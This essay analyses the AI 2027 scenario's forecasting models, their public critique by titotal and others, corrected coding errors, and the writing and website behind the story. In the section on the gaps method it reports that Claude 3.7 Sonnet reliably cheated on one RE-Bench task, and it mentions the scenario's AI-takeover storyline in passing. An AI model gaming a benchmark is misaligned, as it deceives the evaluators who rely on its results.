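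Tom Davidson, whose model the team had simplified for its practice scenario, is less optimistic about these returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect each doubling of total research effort to double the value of the AIs' research work about four times. Davidson's best guess in 2022 was two doublings, and his later estimate is 1.2. Any figure above one makes progress accelerate, so the dispute is about how much it accelerates. Davidson mainly measures how much less computing power new algorithms need to match old results. Kokotajlo and Lifland object that this misses abilities that old methods couldn't reach at any scale, just as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen couldn't match the best chess programs even with billions of years of study. Their objection is a good reason to use a higher figure than Davidson's, but it doesn't show how much higher it should be.

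Kokotajlo says the takeoff modelling informed which milestones the story uses and what their multipliers are, and Lifland told Filan that it informed how far apart the milestones are. Neither could say how much it had changed the story's overall speed, though Kokotajlo thought an early, crude version might have made a significant difference. The team was still working on the model at the last minute, and by then it was mostly a check. Some of the forecast's dates differ from the story's because, according to a footnote in the forecast, the authors kept adjusting their estimates after fixing the story's sequence.

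### FutureSearch's estimates

FutureSearch's outside estimates covered timelines, takeoff and revenue. The AI Futures Project names FutureSearch's forecasters as Tom Liptay, Finn Hambly, Sergio Abriola and Tolga Bilge. It also thanks Bilge for reviewing the text.

They expected a slower takeoff than the authors did. Their combined median for the time from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher was 0.55 years, compared with the authors' 0.3, which moves the second milestone from July to October 2027. Three of them also estimated the time from there to a superintelligent AI researcher, assuming that the superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027. Their median was one year, compared with the authors' 0.3. With these figures, the superintelligent AI researcher would arrive around October 2028, eleven months later than in the story.

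The forecasters expected this second gap to need less human work than the authors did, 11.5 years against 19, but to take longer, so they must have expected much less help from AI. Dividing the median for human work by the median for actual time gives a crude estimate of how much AI speeds up research during this period, about 11 times on FutureSearch's figures and about 60 times on the authors'. The forecasters agreed that AI would compress years of research into months, but they didn't endorse the story's pace. They also used the authors' milestones and assumed a superhuman coder in March 2027, so their estimates can't show whether the takeoff starts then.

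FutureSearch described how OpenBrain's revenue could reach $100 billion a year by mid-2027. It found that the fastest-growing companies had taken less and less time to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion. Doing so in four years would be a record, but in line with the trend. FutureSearch also outlined which AI agents customers would pay for and at what prices. Dean reports this work alongside his own projection, in which revenue grows from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027.

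### Timelines

In the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic estimate when the leading company will have a superhuman coder for its own use. The simpler of their two methods extends a trend published by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR measures the length of the coding tasks AIs can complete by how long they take skilled humans. That length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months since. The other method adds time for the differences between such tests and real work.

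*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a version of the supplement posted on a forum, states that all the forecasts give a substantial chance of superhuman coders arriving in 2027. The forecasts assume no war, pandemic or other large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supply chains. Each assumption makes the forecast date earlier. Lifland's median was 2030 after he allowed for factors outside the model.

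An expandable note in the scenario's March 2027 chapter summarises the forecast and explains why the team expects a superhuman coder in early 2027. The explanation starts with METR's trend, but the team can't have derived the date from it. When a reader asked why the curve bent upwards instead of following a plain exponential, a member of the AI Futures Project answered that the team had formed its views and mostly finished writing before METR published the graph, and that it "wasn't causally relevant to our timelines".

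The story's date came from Kokotajlo's views in early 2024, which Lifland described to Filan. Kokotajlo thought AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, in which they have to notice their own mistakes and change course. Companies had done little training for this, so he thought increasing it tenfold a few times might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark that looked likely to outlast 2027. Kokotajlo adds that he had a crude, early version of what became the forecast's second method. The part of the forecast that uses METR's trend therefore justifies the date but doesn't explain how it was chosen.

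The modelling was also a useful check, since it led two of the authors to change their forecasts. Together with other new evidence, it moved Kokotajlo's median for AGI from 2027 to 2028. Lifland's moved earlier. He told Filan that a year before publication he would have said the mid-2030s, and that after working on the forecast he was at about 2031. Neither change altered the story. Kokotajlo says the team would have rewritten it if the model had made 2027 look implausible, but that is a weak test, because a year can be plausible and still be unlikely.

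### Did the research produce the story?

Oliver Habryka, who helped build the website, thought the modelling had informed the story only vaguely. He compared it to a rough estimate a blogger makes halfway through a post to check that an idea isn't crazy, and said the team should ideally have told readers this at the top of the supplements. He thought any team members who saw it differently were probably confused about where their own beliefs came from. Kokotajlo replied that this was somewhat accurate but undersold the supplements.

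Alexander rates the supplements much higher. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, he complained that many people had missed them and said they turn the scenario "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution".

Habryka is about right on the date but too dismissive of the compute figures and the AIs' goals, which the team took directly from its research. Alexander is making a different point, that sceptical readers can test their own assumptions. Someone who thinks superhuman coders would only double the speed of research can replace the 5 in the takeoff calculation with 2 and see how the dates change. They can do this whether the authors did the calculation before or after writing the chapter, and the authors' prior belief in the conclusion doesn't make the argument worse.

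The order still matters to a reader who can't check the argument and has to rely on the authors' judgement. People who have chosen an answer tend to look harder for mistakes in calculations that disagree with it. A forecast that led its authors to 2027 would therefore be stronger evidence than one they finished after choosing 2027 and found compatible with it. "Research-backed" is accurate if it means that arguments support the story, but many readers probably took it to mean that the arguments came first.

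### Why the year stayed 2027

The team considered setting the story about a year later to match Kokotajlo's new median. They decided against it because it would have required a lot of rewriting, and Kokotajlo thought a later date wouldn't really have changed the implications.

Suppose someone gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving before 2027, 25% in 2027 and 14% in 2028, and spreads the remaining 46% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the chance of arrival is 40% by the end of 2027 and 54% by the end of 2028, so the median falls in 2028. Moving ten percentage points from later years into 2027 would bring the median back to 2027. A one-year change in a median can therefore reflect quite a small change of mind. But this forecaster also thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027, the year in the scenario's title.

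The other authors' median forecasts were further from the title's 2027. Lifland's was 2030 for a superhuman coder and about 2031 for AGI. The AI Futures Project maintains that every forecaster placed 2027 among the most likely years for a superhuman coder. This claim is weaker than it may seem, because when a forecast covers ten or twenty years, several years can be nearly tied as the most likely, each with a fairly small probability.

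The team did disclose the difference. Kokotajlo says the site's first footnote recorded it at launch, and that he also posted about it separately and explained it to the New York Times columnist. People complained anyway, and he said he hadn't expected them to make such a big deal of it. In a note added to the introduction on 22 November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings", the AI Futures Project said that the team doesn't know exactly when AGI will be built and that the authors' medians were "somewhat longer" than 2027. By then the team had lengthened its forecast, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) lengthened it again in December.

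The complaints have some merit. Far more people see a title than a footnote, and most would take "AI 2027" to mean that the authors expect AGI by then. In the main text's note on why uncertainty grows after 2026, the AI Futures Project describes AIs going from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans during 2027, and calls this "roughly our median guess". The sentence seems to be about how fast AI improves once that process is under way, but a reader could easily take it as a median for the date.

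Kokotajlo's defence is also reasonable up to a point. A reader who is persuaded that superhuman AI might arrive in 2027 should prepare in much the same way even if the most likely date is a year later. But moving the story back a year would have changed the plot as well as the dates. By Dean's figures, the world's AI computing power would have more than doubled in the extra year. China would have had longer to build its protected data centre and, perhaps, to catch up. The committee's vote on Agent-4 would have moved to October 2028, a few weeks before an American presidential election.

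## The timelines model and its public audit

The AI Futures Project published the code for its timelines model and the forecasters' estimates, so outsiders could rerun the calculation with their own numbers. The model is a simulation. A forecaster gives a range for each uncertain quantity. The program then picks a random value from each range, calculates when the superhuman coder arrives, and repeats this thousands of times.

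Lifland and Jurkovic did this in two ways. In the time-horizon method, they extended METR's trend. In the gaps method, they added up the time AIs would still need after mastering a benchmark (a standard test).

### The time-horizon method

An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human. The AI Futures Project starts from 15 minutes, METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The forecaster then has to decide how long a superhuman coder's horizon must be and how quickly the horizon will grow.

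Lifland thought an AI that could fairly consistently finish six-month projects should be able to automate large coding projects. But METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real work, such as poor feedback, and the people METR timed weren't always experts. He therefore set the requirement at ten years on METR's scale, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic set it at 1.5 months. Both used a doubling time of 4.5 months, between METR's long-term trend and the faster recent one.

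They also assigned probabilities to three possible growth curves. Lifland put 45% on exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45% on superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Jurkovic put 50% and 40% on these. Both put the remaining 10% on growth in which each doubling takes longer than the one before.

The difference between the first two shapes is large. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so getting there from 15 minutes takes about 9.4 doublings. At 4.5 months each, that is 42 months. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, n doublings take

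T = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months,

which is about 28 months when n is 9.4. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so T never reaches 45 months. On this curve, the AI passes every finite task length before month 45, around the end of 2028.

This limit also makes the choice of requirement matter much less. Lifland's ten years is 80 times Jurkovic's 1.5 months. If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon reaches Jurkovic's figure after 45 months and Lifland's after 73. If the doubling time shrinks, the horizon reaches them after 29 and 37 months.

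The program then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models internally than they release. Finally, it shortens the remaining time to account for AIs helping with AI research. In the model, half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and AI help speeds up only the algorithmic half. The multiplier on algorithmic progress starts at about 1.1. By the time the superhuman coder arrives, it reaches 8.5 on Lifland's median estimate and 5.5 on Jurkovic's.

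Lifland's median from this method was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2033.

### The gaps method

The gaps method uses RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, as its benchmark. The forecasters used five of its seven tasks, dropping one because a model could do well by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. The best AI score was about 0.6, and they counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours.

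An AI that saturates RE-Bench still can't replace a company's engineers. The forecasters listed what it would have to learn next and estimated how many months each step would take at the 2024 pace of progress.

| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long coding projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
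| Engineering complexity | Projects that involve files totalling over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Projects that span several connected codebases | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
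| Other | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The program again shortens these totals to allow for AI help.

The forecasters had reasonable data for the time horizon and for cost and speed, but much less for the rest. For feedback loops, Jurkovic estimated that letting an AI make several attempts and keep the best-scoring one was worth four to eight months of progress on RE-Bench. He guessed that this was a third of the gap, which made the whole gap 12 to 24 months. He then supposed that AIs would already have closed about half of it, and settled on three months. FutureSearch doubted that AIs would soon plan as well as humans without cheap feedback, and estimated 18 months.

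Lifland trusted this method more because it dealt with the gaps explicitly. His median was December 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. FutureSearch explained in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that it added about a year because governments might intervene and leading companies might stumble or not make superhuman coders their top priority.

Lifland's revised model, dated 7 May 2025, moved his medians to February 2029 for the time-horizon method and March 2030 for the gaps method. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research effort, which added 13 months to the time-horizon median and eight to the gaps median. Lifland credited Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all the changes.

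### titotal's critique and the shape of the curve

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long post objecting to the model's basic structure as well as its numbers. Lifland checked a draft for factual errors and replied in a comment soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project gave a much fuller reply that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

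titotal's central objection was to the superexponential curve. The forecasters had given it 40% or more of the probability, but they had barely explained why each doubling should be exactly 10% shorter, and they had put no uncertainty on that figure. titotal also thought their arguments for acceleration were weak. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. As titotal pointed out, this makes recent progress look faster than it really was, so it counts against acceleration. The team conceded the point and withdrew the argument.

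Another argument was that METR's doubling time had shortened since 2024. METR had warned that this might be a one-time gain, and the team agreed that it was weak evidence. The forecasters had also suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, because AIs learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of long projects.

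The team continued to defend the superexponential curve. In December they said that their original reasoning had been underdeveloped, but that they should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45%. METR's scale measures tasks by how long humans take, so an AI that outperforms humans at every length has an infinite horizon. If some finite amount of computing power and algorithmic progress is enough to build such an AI, the curve must eventually become vertical.

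This is a good argument that the curve bends somewhere, but the forecast depends on it bending early. In the original model, the superexponential runs speed up from the first doubling. Lifland wrote in the same reply that he would expect substantial acceleration to begin with tasks of weeks to months, and that his curve was too aggressive for shorter tasks. The May revision had partly addressed this by delaying the acceleration in many runs. It had also made the rate of shrinkage uncertain, which added only about a month to the median.

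titotal raised a further difficulty at the far end of the curve. With the median numbers, the horizon goes from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks. AI help can't explain this jump, because the model counts that separately.

### The starting point

A Reddit user called mambo-12345 changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and ran the code. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035. titotal traced this to the formula, which limits the total time to 45 months based only on the first doubling time and the rate at which later doubling times shrink. Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings. If every doubling took the same time, reaching 167 hours would then take 17 years, but because each takes less time than the last, it takes just under 45 months.

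The team disputed that this was a flaw. They argued that if doublings get easier as AIs improve, a much weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time. If their curve is extended backwards, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years. Their argument addresses the nanosecond experiment, but it also means a user can't sensibly change one input without working out what the others should be.

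titotal also complained that the model treats the 15 minutes as exactly known, although METR's chart has wide error bars. The team thought adding uncertainty was plausible but would make little difference. The objections to the starting point didn't change the forecast.

### The speed-up error

titotal next ran the model backwards. The program has AI help speeding up research smoothly over time, so it also implies a speed for earlier years. For 2022, that speed was only about 0.6, compared with 1.1 in 2025, which would mean that AI progress had become 66% faster in three years. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

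In June, Lifland replied that the team hadn't had the chance to dig deeply into this part of the critique and probably wouldn't get to it. He thought the speed-up from AI help seemed reasonable. By December, the team had found an error in the code. Lifland had meant the extra speed, the part of the multiplier above 1, to grow by a constant percentage. The program applied the growth to the whole multiplier. Halfway from 1.1 to 8.5, the two calculations give

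intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

as published: √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06.

The published model therefore greatly overestimated how much AIs would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. The team acknowledged the error, and correcting it made the median forecast about nine months later.

The correction and the May changes together moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029. Of those 27 months, 18 came from the May revision and nine from fixing the error that titotal's test exposed. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team called this a substantial change but a normal one for a young field.

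### Fit to past data

When titotal compared the model's curves with METR's past measurements, the exponential curve fitted loosely and the superexponential curve barely fitted. The team blamed the poor fit on the same error. With the error corrected, the superexponential curve fits much better, but the exponential curve fits the earliest points worse. The team admitted that the good fit was partly luck, since they hadn't tested it before publication.

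Even a good fit would be weak evidence for a curve, because METR had only 11 data points. titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which points to ignore, and endorsed none of them.

| Curve | Assumption | Reaches 1.5-month tasks | Reaches ten-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling is 20% shorter than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
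| Time-horizon method | Each doubling is 10% shorter, and AIs speed up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| New normal | The fast doubling of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Growth speeds up slowly, in line with all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's trend | The long-term doubling time continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Progress soon levels off | Never | Never |

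The team agreed with this part and said it would have fitted well on their own blog. They do not claim that the data are enough to establish their curve over others, so they rely on the conceptual arguments about long tasks to support it.

### The unused benchmark fit and the misleading graph

The supplement includes a curve, fitted to RE-Bench scores, that predicts saturation in 2026. titotal found that the code never uses this curve. The forecasters instead entered their own ranges, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The fit also depends on a guessed maximum score of 2.0. When titotal let the data determine the maximum, it came out only slightly above the scores AIs had already reached.

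The team defended the guess, arguing that a ceiling of about 0.5 makes no sense when METR's reference solutions score 1.0. They also pointed out that the supplement listed the forecasters' ranges, and titotal withdrew a claim that it didn't. The team agreed that the link between the fit and the forecast was unclear and added a sentence to explain it. They also basically agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose. It was left over from a version of the model that the team had built before METR published its time-horizon paper.

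titotal's other discovery was a graph on the AI 2027 website. It showed time horizons rising along a curve on which each doubling gets 15% easier, although the model used 10%, and the curve didn't come from the model at all. The graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Alexander and Kokotajlo had since shared versions of it as new AI models came out, and had noted that the results seemed to match the prediction.

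The team conceded the mistake, apologised and replaced the graph. While checking it, they found a coding error that had moved the curve further from the one they intended. Lifland had planned to use a curve from the model but ran out of time. The team still thought titotal overstated the problem, because the model's typical path was lower in 2025 than the curve on the graph, so the new results would have looked even better compared with that path. The forecast didn't change, since no calculation used the graph, but readers who took the graph for the model's output were judging a curve the model hadn't produced.

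### Mowshowitz's assessment

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, called the substance of the critique excellent in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* (2025), but objected to its tone, starting with the word "bad" in its title. He agreed that the model needed more uncertainty in almost every parameter, that the argument about release dates pointed the wrong way, and that the gap estimates were mostly guesses. He thought titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics, when decision-makers' usual alternative is a guess with no model behind it.

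He also pressed a point that titotal did not pursue. Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed by a factor of 80 about the horizon that a superhuman coder needs, yet they chose the same horizon for the first step of the gaps method. This is probably partly because Lifland's ten-year horizon already allowed for the differences between METR's tasks and real work, which the gaps method adds separately.

Mowshowitz concluded that the objections affected the specific estimates but not the fundamental findings. He considered 2027 a plausible year for a superhuman coder, though his own median was substantially later. His conclusion seems fair for the broad claim that superhuman coders might arrive soon, but he was too quick to dismiss testing the model against the past, since running it backwards exposed the nine-month error. He thought it wasn't worth designing equations to match earlier years when the acceleration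 was supposed to come in the future.

### The December 2025 replacement

The AI Futures Project replaced both methods on 31 December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which covers timelines and takeoff together. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model still starts from METR's time-horizon trend and a guess about the horizon an automated coder needs. But it ties the horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time, so progress can slow if investment or chip production does. Effective compute combines computing power with better algorithms. After coding is automated, the model tracks "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them.

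The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Its median for the superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the old model. Most of the difference came from more careful modelling of how much AIs speed up research before they can do all the coding. The team said these improvements changed their views more than new evidence since April did.

Several of titotal's objections no longer apply. The RE-Bench step is gone, a single optional gap has replaced the list of separate gaps, and a website lets anyone change the parameters and see the results. The superexponential curve remains, though users can choose exponential growth instead. Under the superexponential curve, each doubling is now a median of 8% easier than the last, down from 10%.

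The complaint about complexity still applies. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and offers an alternative with eight. It also notes that changing only the parameter for whether doublings get easier could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. titotal had found much the same weakness in the old model. The AI Futures team has since added simpler methods. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), each author weighted three ways of dating the automated coder, one of which has only three parameters. The same update estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted.

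With Lifland's parameters, the new model gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and for shortages of training data. Kokotajlo still felt that an automated coder was no more than five years away, but he mostly relied on the model rather than his intuition.

### Publishing first and checking later

Anyone could test the published code, and several people did. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its writer had set the chance of superexponential growth to roughly zero because the curve looked suspicious, but had missed many of the problems that titotal later described. Finding errors in open code still requires someone to spend the time, and titotal had at first meant to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail. titotal looked into the model only because the scenario kept spreading.

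The economist Tyler Cowen took the critique as proof that work on AI risk needs traditional peer review. Mowshowitz replied that the exchange was itself the review: "This is the peer! This is the review!" One of his readers objected that peer review comes before publication because most people who will ever read AI 2027 read it before anyone had corrected it. The speed-up error supports this objection, since almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks and the team didn't announce the error until eight months after launch. They said they would have caught it if they had run the model backwards before publishing.

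The corrections also did not change the story. Lifland's time-horizon median moved by more than two years, but OpenBrain still gets its superhuman coder in March 2027 because the team had chosen that date before finishing the model.

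## Handing the forecast to a professional writer

The scenario was still a spreadsheet when Scott Alexander first read it. He began helping in October 2024, and six months later the team published it as a story on a website built for it.

### What Alexander did

Accounts of Alexander's role differ mostly in emphasis. The AI Futures Project says that he volunteered to rewrite its content in an engaging style and that "the fun parts of the text are his and the boring parts are ours". Kevin Roose, in a New York Times column republished by The Star, reported that the group spent nearly a year honing hundreds of predictions, then brought in a writer to help turn them into a story. Alexander told Patel that the team had asked him to help, so "volunteered" probably means that he worked unpaid, not that the idea was his. He agreed partly because Kokotajlo had been willing to give up millions of dollars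 to speak freely about OpenAI, which Alexander took as a strong sign of honesty.

His own account of his role has varied. At publication he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he had been doing "some writing and publicity work" part-time, and that he couldn't take credit for the forecast or even for most of the writing. In the blog's *Open Thread 412*, in late 2025, he stressed that the project didn't employ him and wrote, "I just rewrite some of their drafts." In *Introducing Plan A*, posted there in July 2026, he recalled doing "a lot of writing" for AI 2027, more than for the team's follow-up scenario.

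These accounts can all be true, because AI 2027, with its footnotes, expandable notes and supplements, is long enough that someone could write a lot of it and still have written well under half. He also had a different reason for each statement. In April 2025 he was directing attention towards the forecasters. In late 2025 he was separating his public persona from theirs, because they think hard about their image and he considered himself "more of a loose cannon". In 2026 he was explaining why the new scenario didn't name him as a co-author.

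By these accounts, the team had the forecast and at least the outline of the plot before Alexander started writing. He then spent about six months, part-time and unpaid, rewriting other people's material. Lifland recalled that Larsen did much of the drafting towards the end, so a good deal of what Alexander rewrote was probably Larsen's. His colleagues could presumably overrule him on wording, since they cut his phrase "Golden Path" from a draft of the follow-up. The team doesn't appear to have said which passages of AI 2027 are his, or whether he ever changed an event in the story.

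### Prose, plot and publicity

A writer in Alexander's position might make the text readable, choose what to dramatise, or bring in an audience. The evidence that he did so is stronger for some of these than for others.

Scott Alexander made the text more readable. He told Dwarkesh Patel that people hear executives predict AGI in three years, look at today's chatbots and conclude that the prediction is crazy. The scenario was meant to supply the "transitional fossils", the steps in between, so that the later events would "feel earned". He called this the easy part and said the hard part was being right. Even if readers find that the steps connect, they still have to judge how likely each one is.

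There is much less evidence that he chose what to dramatise. In the column The Star republished, Lifland described taking the events the team expected and trying to make them engaging, which suggests the events came first. But a forecast of chip counts and research speeds doesn't determine which characters the reader follows, or how much space goes to spies and how much to safety researchers. The critic SE Gyges complained in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* that techno-thriller material about the arms race with China overwhelms the AI safety message, possibly because one of the authors rewrote the piece to be more entertaining. The rewrite can't have introduced the arms race, because Alexander remembers finding it in the spreadsheet. It may have made the race more prominent, but only the earlier drafts could show that.

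He also helped bring in an audience. He rarely does podcasts, but he joined Kokotajlo on Patel's because he hoped, as he wrote on Astral Codex Ten, that "my celebrity will get people to pay attention" to what Kokotajlo was saying. He compared the two of them to an aid expert discussing a famine with a concerned Hollywood actor. He helped defend the forecast too. According to passages from his own blog collected in Scene Wiki's *AI Futures Project*, he wrote or co-wrote posts for the team's blog, including the round-up in which the team answered its early critics.

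By late 2025 Alexander thought the podcast had probably made him seem more central to the project than he was, and he said he would step back from writing for its blog. The publicity may also have misled people about what he believed. Many readers came to AI 2027 because they trusted him, but his median for the intelligence explosion was later than Kokotajlo's, and he expected automation to go more slowly than it does in the story.

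### How a number becomes an event

The June 2027 chapter presents the forecast both as numbers and as a story. In an expandable note, the AI Futures Project puts the AI R&D progress multiplier at 10, so OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month. The company uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and another 25% for experiments. The main text describes how this pace affects OpenBrain's researchers, who find each morning that the AIs have made "another week worth of progress" overnight and work longer and longer hours to keep up.

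The conversion is approximate. With a multiplier of 10, eight hours of sleep bring a little over three days of progress. A week's worth takes about 17 hours, the time between leaving the office at five and returning at ten the next morning. In the same chapter, when the researchers suggest an idea, the AIs often reply that they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising. At ten times the normal speed, three weeks equals 30 weeks of ordinary research, so the human idea is about seven months behind.

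Few readers would care whether the researchers wake up to three days of progress or seven. A larger difference is in how much the researchers seem to contribute. At the start of the chapter, most of the humans at OpenBrain can't usefully contribute any more, and some of them watch performance climb on their screens. According to the note, research would slow by 50% without the human researchers. The two statements are compatible because, according to the main text, the best researchers still add value. But someone who reads only the story will probably picture the researchers as spectators, when in the forecast they still double the speed of the work.

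The March chapter is more careful because it gives the impressive number and its limits in the same paragraph. OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed, but they speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding. It isn't known whether Alexander wrote either passage.

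### The website

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, designed the website where most readers read the story. Oliver Habryka, Rafe Kennedy and Raymond Arnold built the site. Kokotajlo told Patel that "cool gadgets and widgets" were part of the reason for publishing on a website. When he copied the first half of the story to a forum, he urged people to read it on the site instead and mentioned its "sliding dashboard", a panel of changing estimates.

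The dashboard adds some of the precision that the prose lacks. Someone who reads about researchers waking up to a week of progress can look across and find the multiplier. But the dashboard also makes guesses look like measurements. OpenBrain's revenue appears as a single figure, although the authors were very unsure of it. A commenter on a fundraising appeal by Lightcone Infrastructure wondered whether the dashboard had helped people think about the content or had mainly conveyed professionalism and a sense of "you should trust this". The graph of time horizons that titotal criticised is a reason to take that suspicion seriously, because it looked as authoritative as everything else on the site but hadn't come from the model.

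In the same appeal, from December 2025, Lightcone claimed about 30% of the credit for the scenario's impact and gave the other 70% to Alexander and the AI Futures team. It reported that the team's own estimates put Lightcone's share closer to 15%. Even 15% is a large share for an organisation that supplied none of the forecasts. The team had paid Lightcone around $100,000, less than the work cost in salaries. Lightcone was asking for donations, which gave it a reason to choose the higher estimate, and neither estimate comes with a method. Its best evidence is that many other groups have since asked it for similar websites. Those requests show that people who publish reports admired the design, but not that it changed readers' minds.

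### Vivid detail and judged probability

Engaging writing has a particular danger in a forecast. A specific detail can make a story seem more likely, even though every added detail that might turn out false makes the whole story less likely. The rule from probability theory is

P(A and B) ≤ P(B),

because whenever A and B both happen, B happens.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how easily people break this rule. They asked 52 people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect to find in four pages of a novel, and asked 53 others the same about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7. The second should be at least as large as the first, since every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but people gave a higher estimate for "ing" words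 because those come to mind more easily.

In their best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. When people ranked statements about her by probability, most put "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". Tversky and Kahneman also described a dull man called Bill, and people thought he was more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz. They tested three groups, from undergraduates with no statistical training to doctoral students who had taken several advanced statistics courses. Some people ranked the combined statement and its parts in one list, and others saw only the combined statement or only its parts. The combined statement ranked higher than its less likely part in all 12 comparisons (two characters,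 three groups and two formats), so statistical training evidently doesn't protect a reader from this mistake.

Another of their experiments is closer to AI 2027 because it concerned political forecasts. According to Everyday Statistics' *The Conjunction Fallacy*, policy experts gave a higher average probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations than to a break in relations for any reason. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay about the research, adds that each group of experts saw only one of the two statements. AI 2027's readers are in a similar position because they read the detailed version without being asked to compare it with a bare statement such as "AI takes control from humans by 2030".

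*Burdensome Details*, another essay on the fallacy, imagines a futurist who predicts an arms race and is asked, "how do you know it will be China?" The AI 2027 team has a reasonable answer, because it estimated China's share of computing power and how far its companies lag behind. It would have more trouble explaining how it knows that China will put its giant data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Details like this make the story feel like a report of real events, but each one makes the whole story less likely to be true.

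The experiments apply only partly to AI 2027. Participants judged statements of a sentence or so, whereas the scenario takes hours to read and has footnotes that argue for many of its claims. The results don't show whether the error grows as a story gets longer, or whether readers who become absorbed in a story change their beliefs permanently.

A reader commenting on *Conjunction Fallacy* pointed out that when people give a detailed event a higher probability than a simple one, their estimate for the simple event may be the mistaken one. Perhaps the experts who judged the break in relations gave too low an estimate because they couldn't think of anything that would cause it, and the mention of Poland corrected this. Kokotajlo's case for writing scenarios depends on something similar happening with AI. A person who has never imagined how AI could take over might sensibly raise their estimate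 of a takeover after reading about one plausible route, though they shouldn't treat that route as the likely one.

Detail can also make people more sceptical. Clara Collier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Asterisk, told him that parts of AI 2027 had felt like science fiction to her, and that many readers had asked why they should trust a sci-fi story. Linda's description wouldn't have provoked that reaction. So the psychology gives good reason to worry about the format, but it doesn't show that the format made people overestimate the risk. Researchers could test this by giving one group a plain summary of the forecast, another the story's text and a third the full website, and then asking everyone for the probability of the same simple event.

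### Drama and dull outcomes

In his column in The Star, Roose raised the separate worry that writers who want a dramatic story may miss more boring outcomes, such as AI being generally well behaved and not causing much trouble. Neither of AI 2027's endings is like that.

The boring outcome is missing mainly because the lead author, Kokotajlo, didn't expect it. In 2024, before Alexander's rewrite, he told Roose that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. Drama probably isn't the main reason, since the team left out some very dramatic events. Replying to an alternative scenario in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay AI, the AI Futures Project explained that it had omitted such shocks because each was less likely than not.

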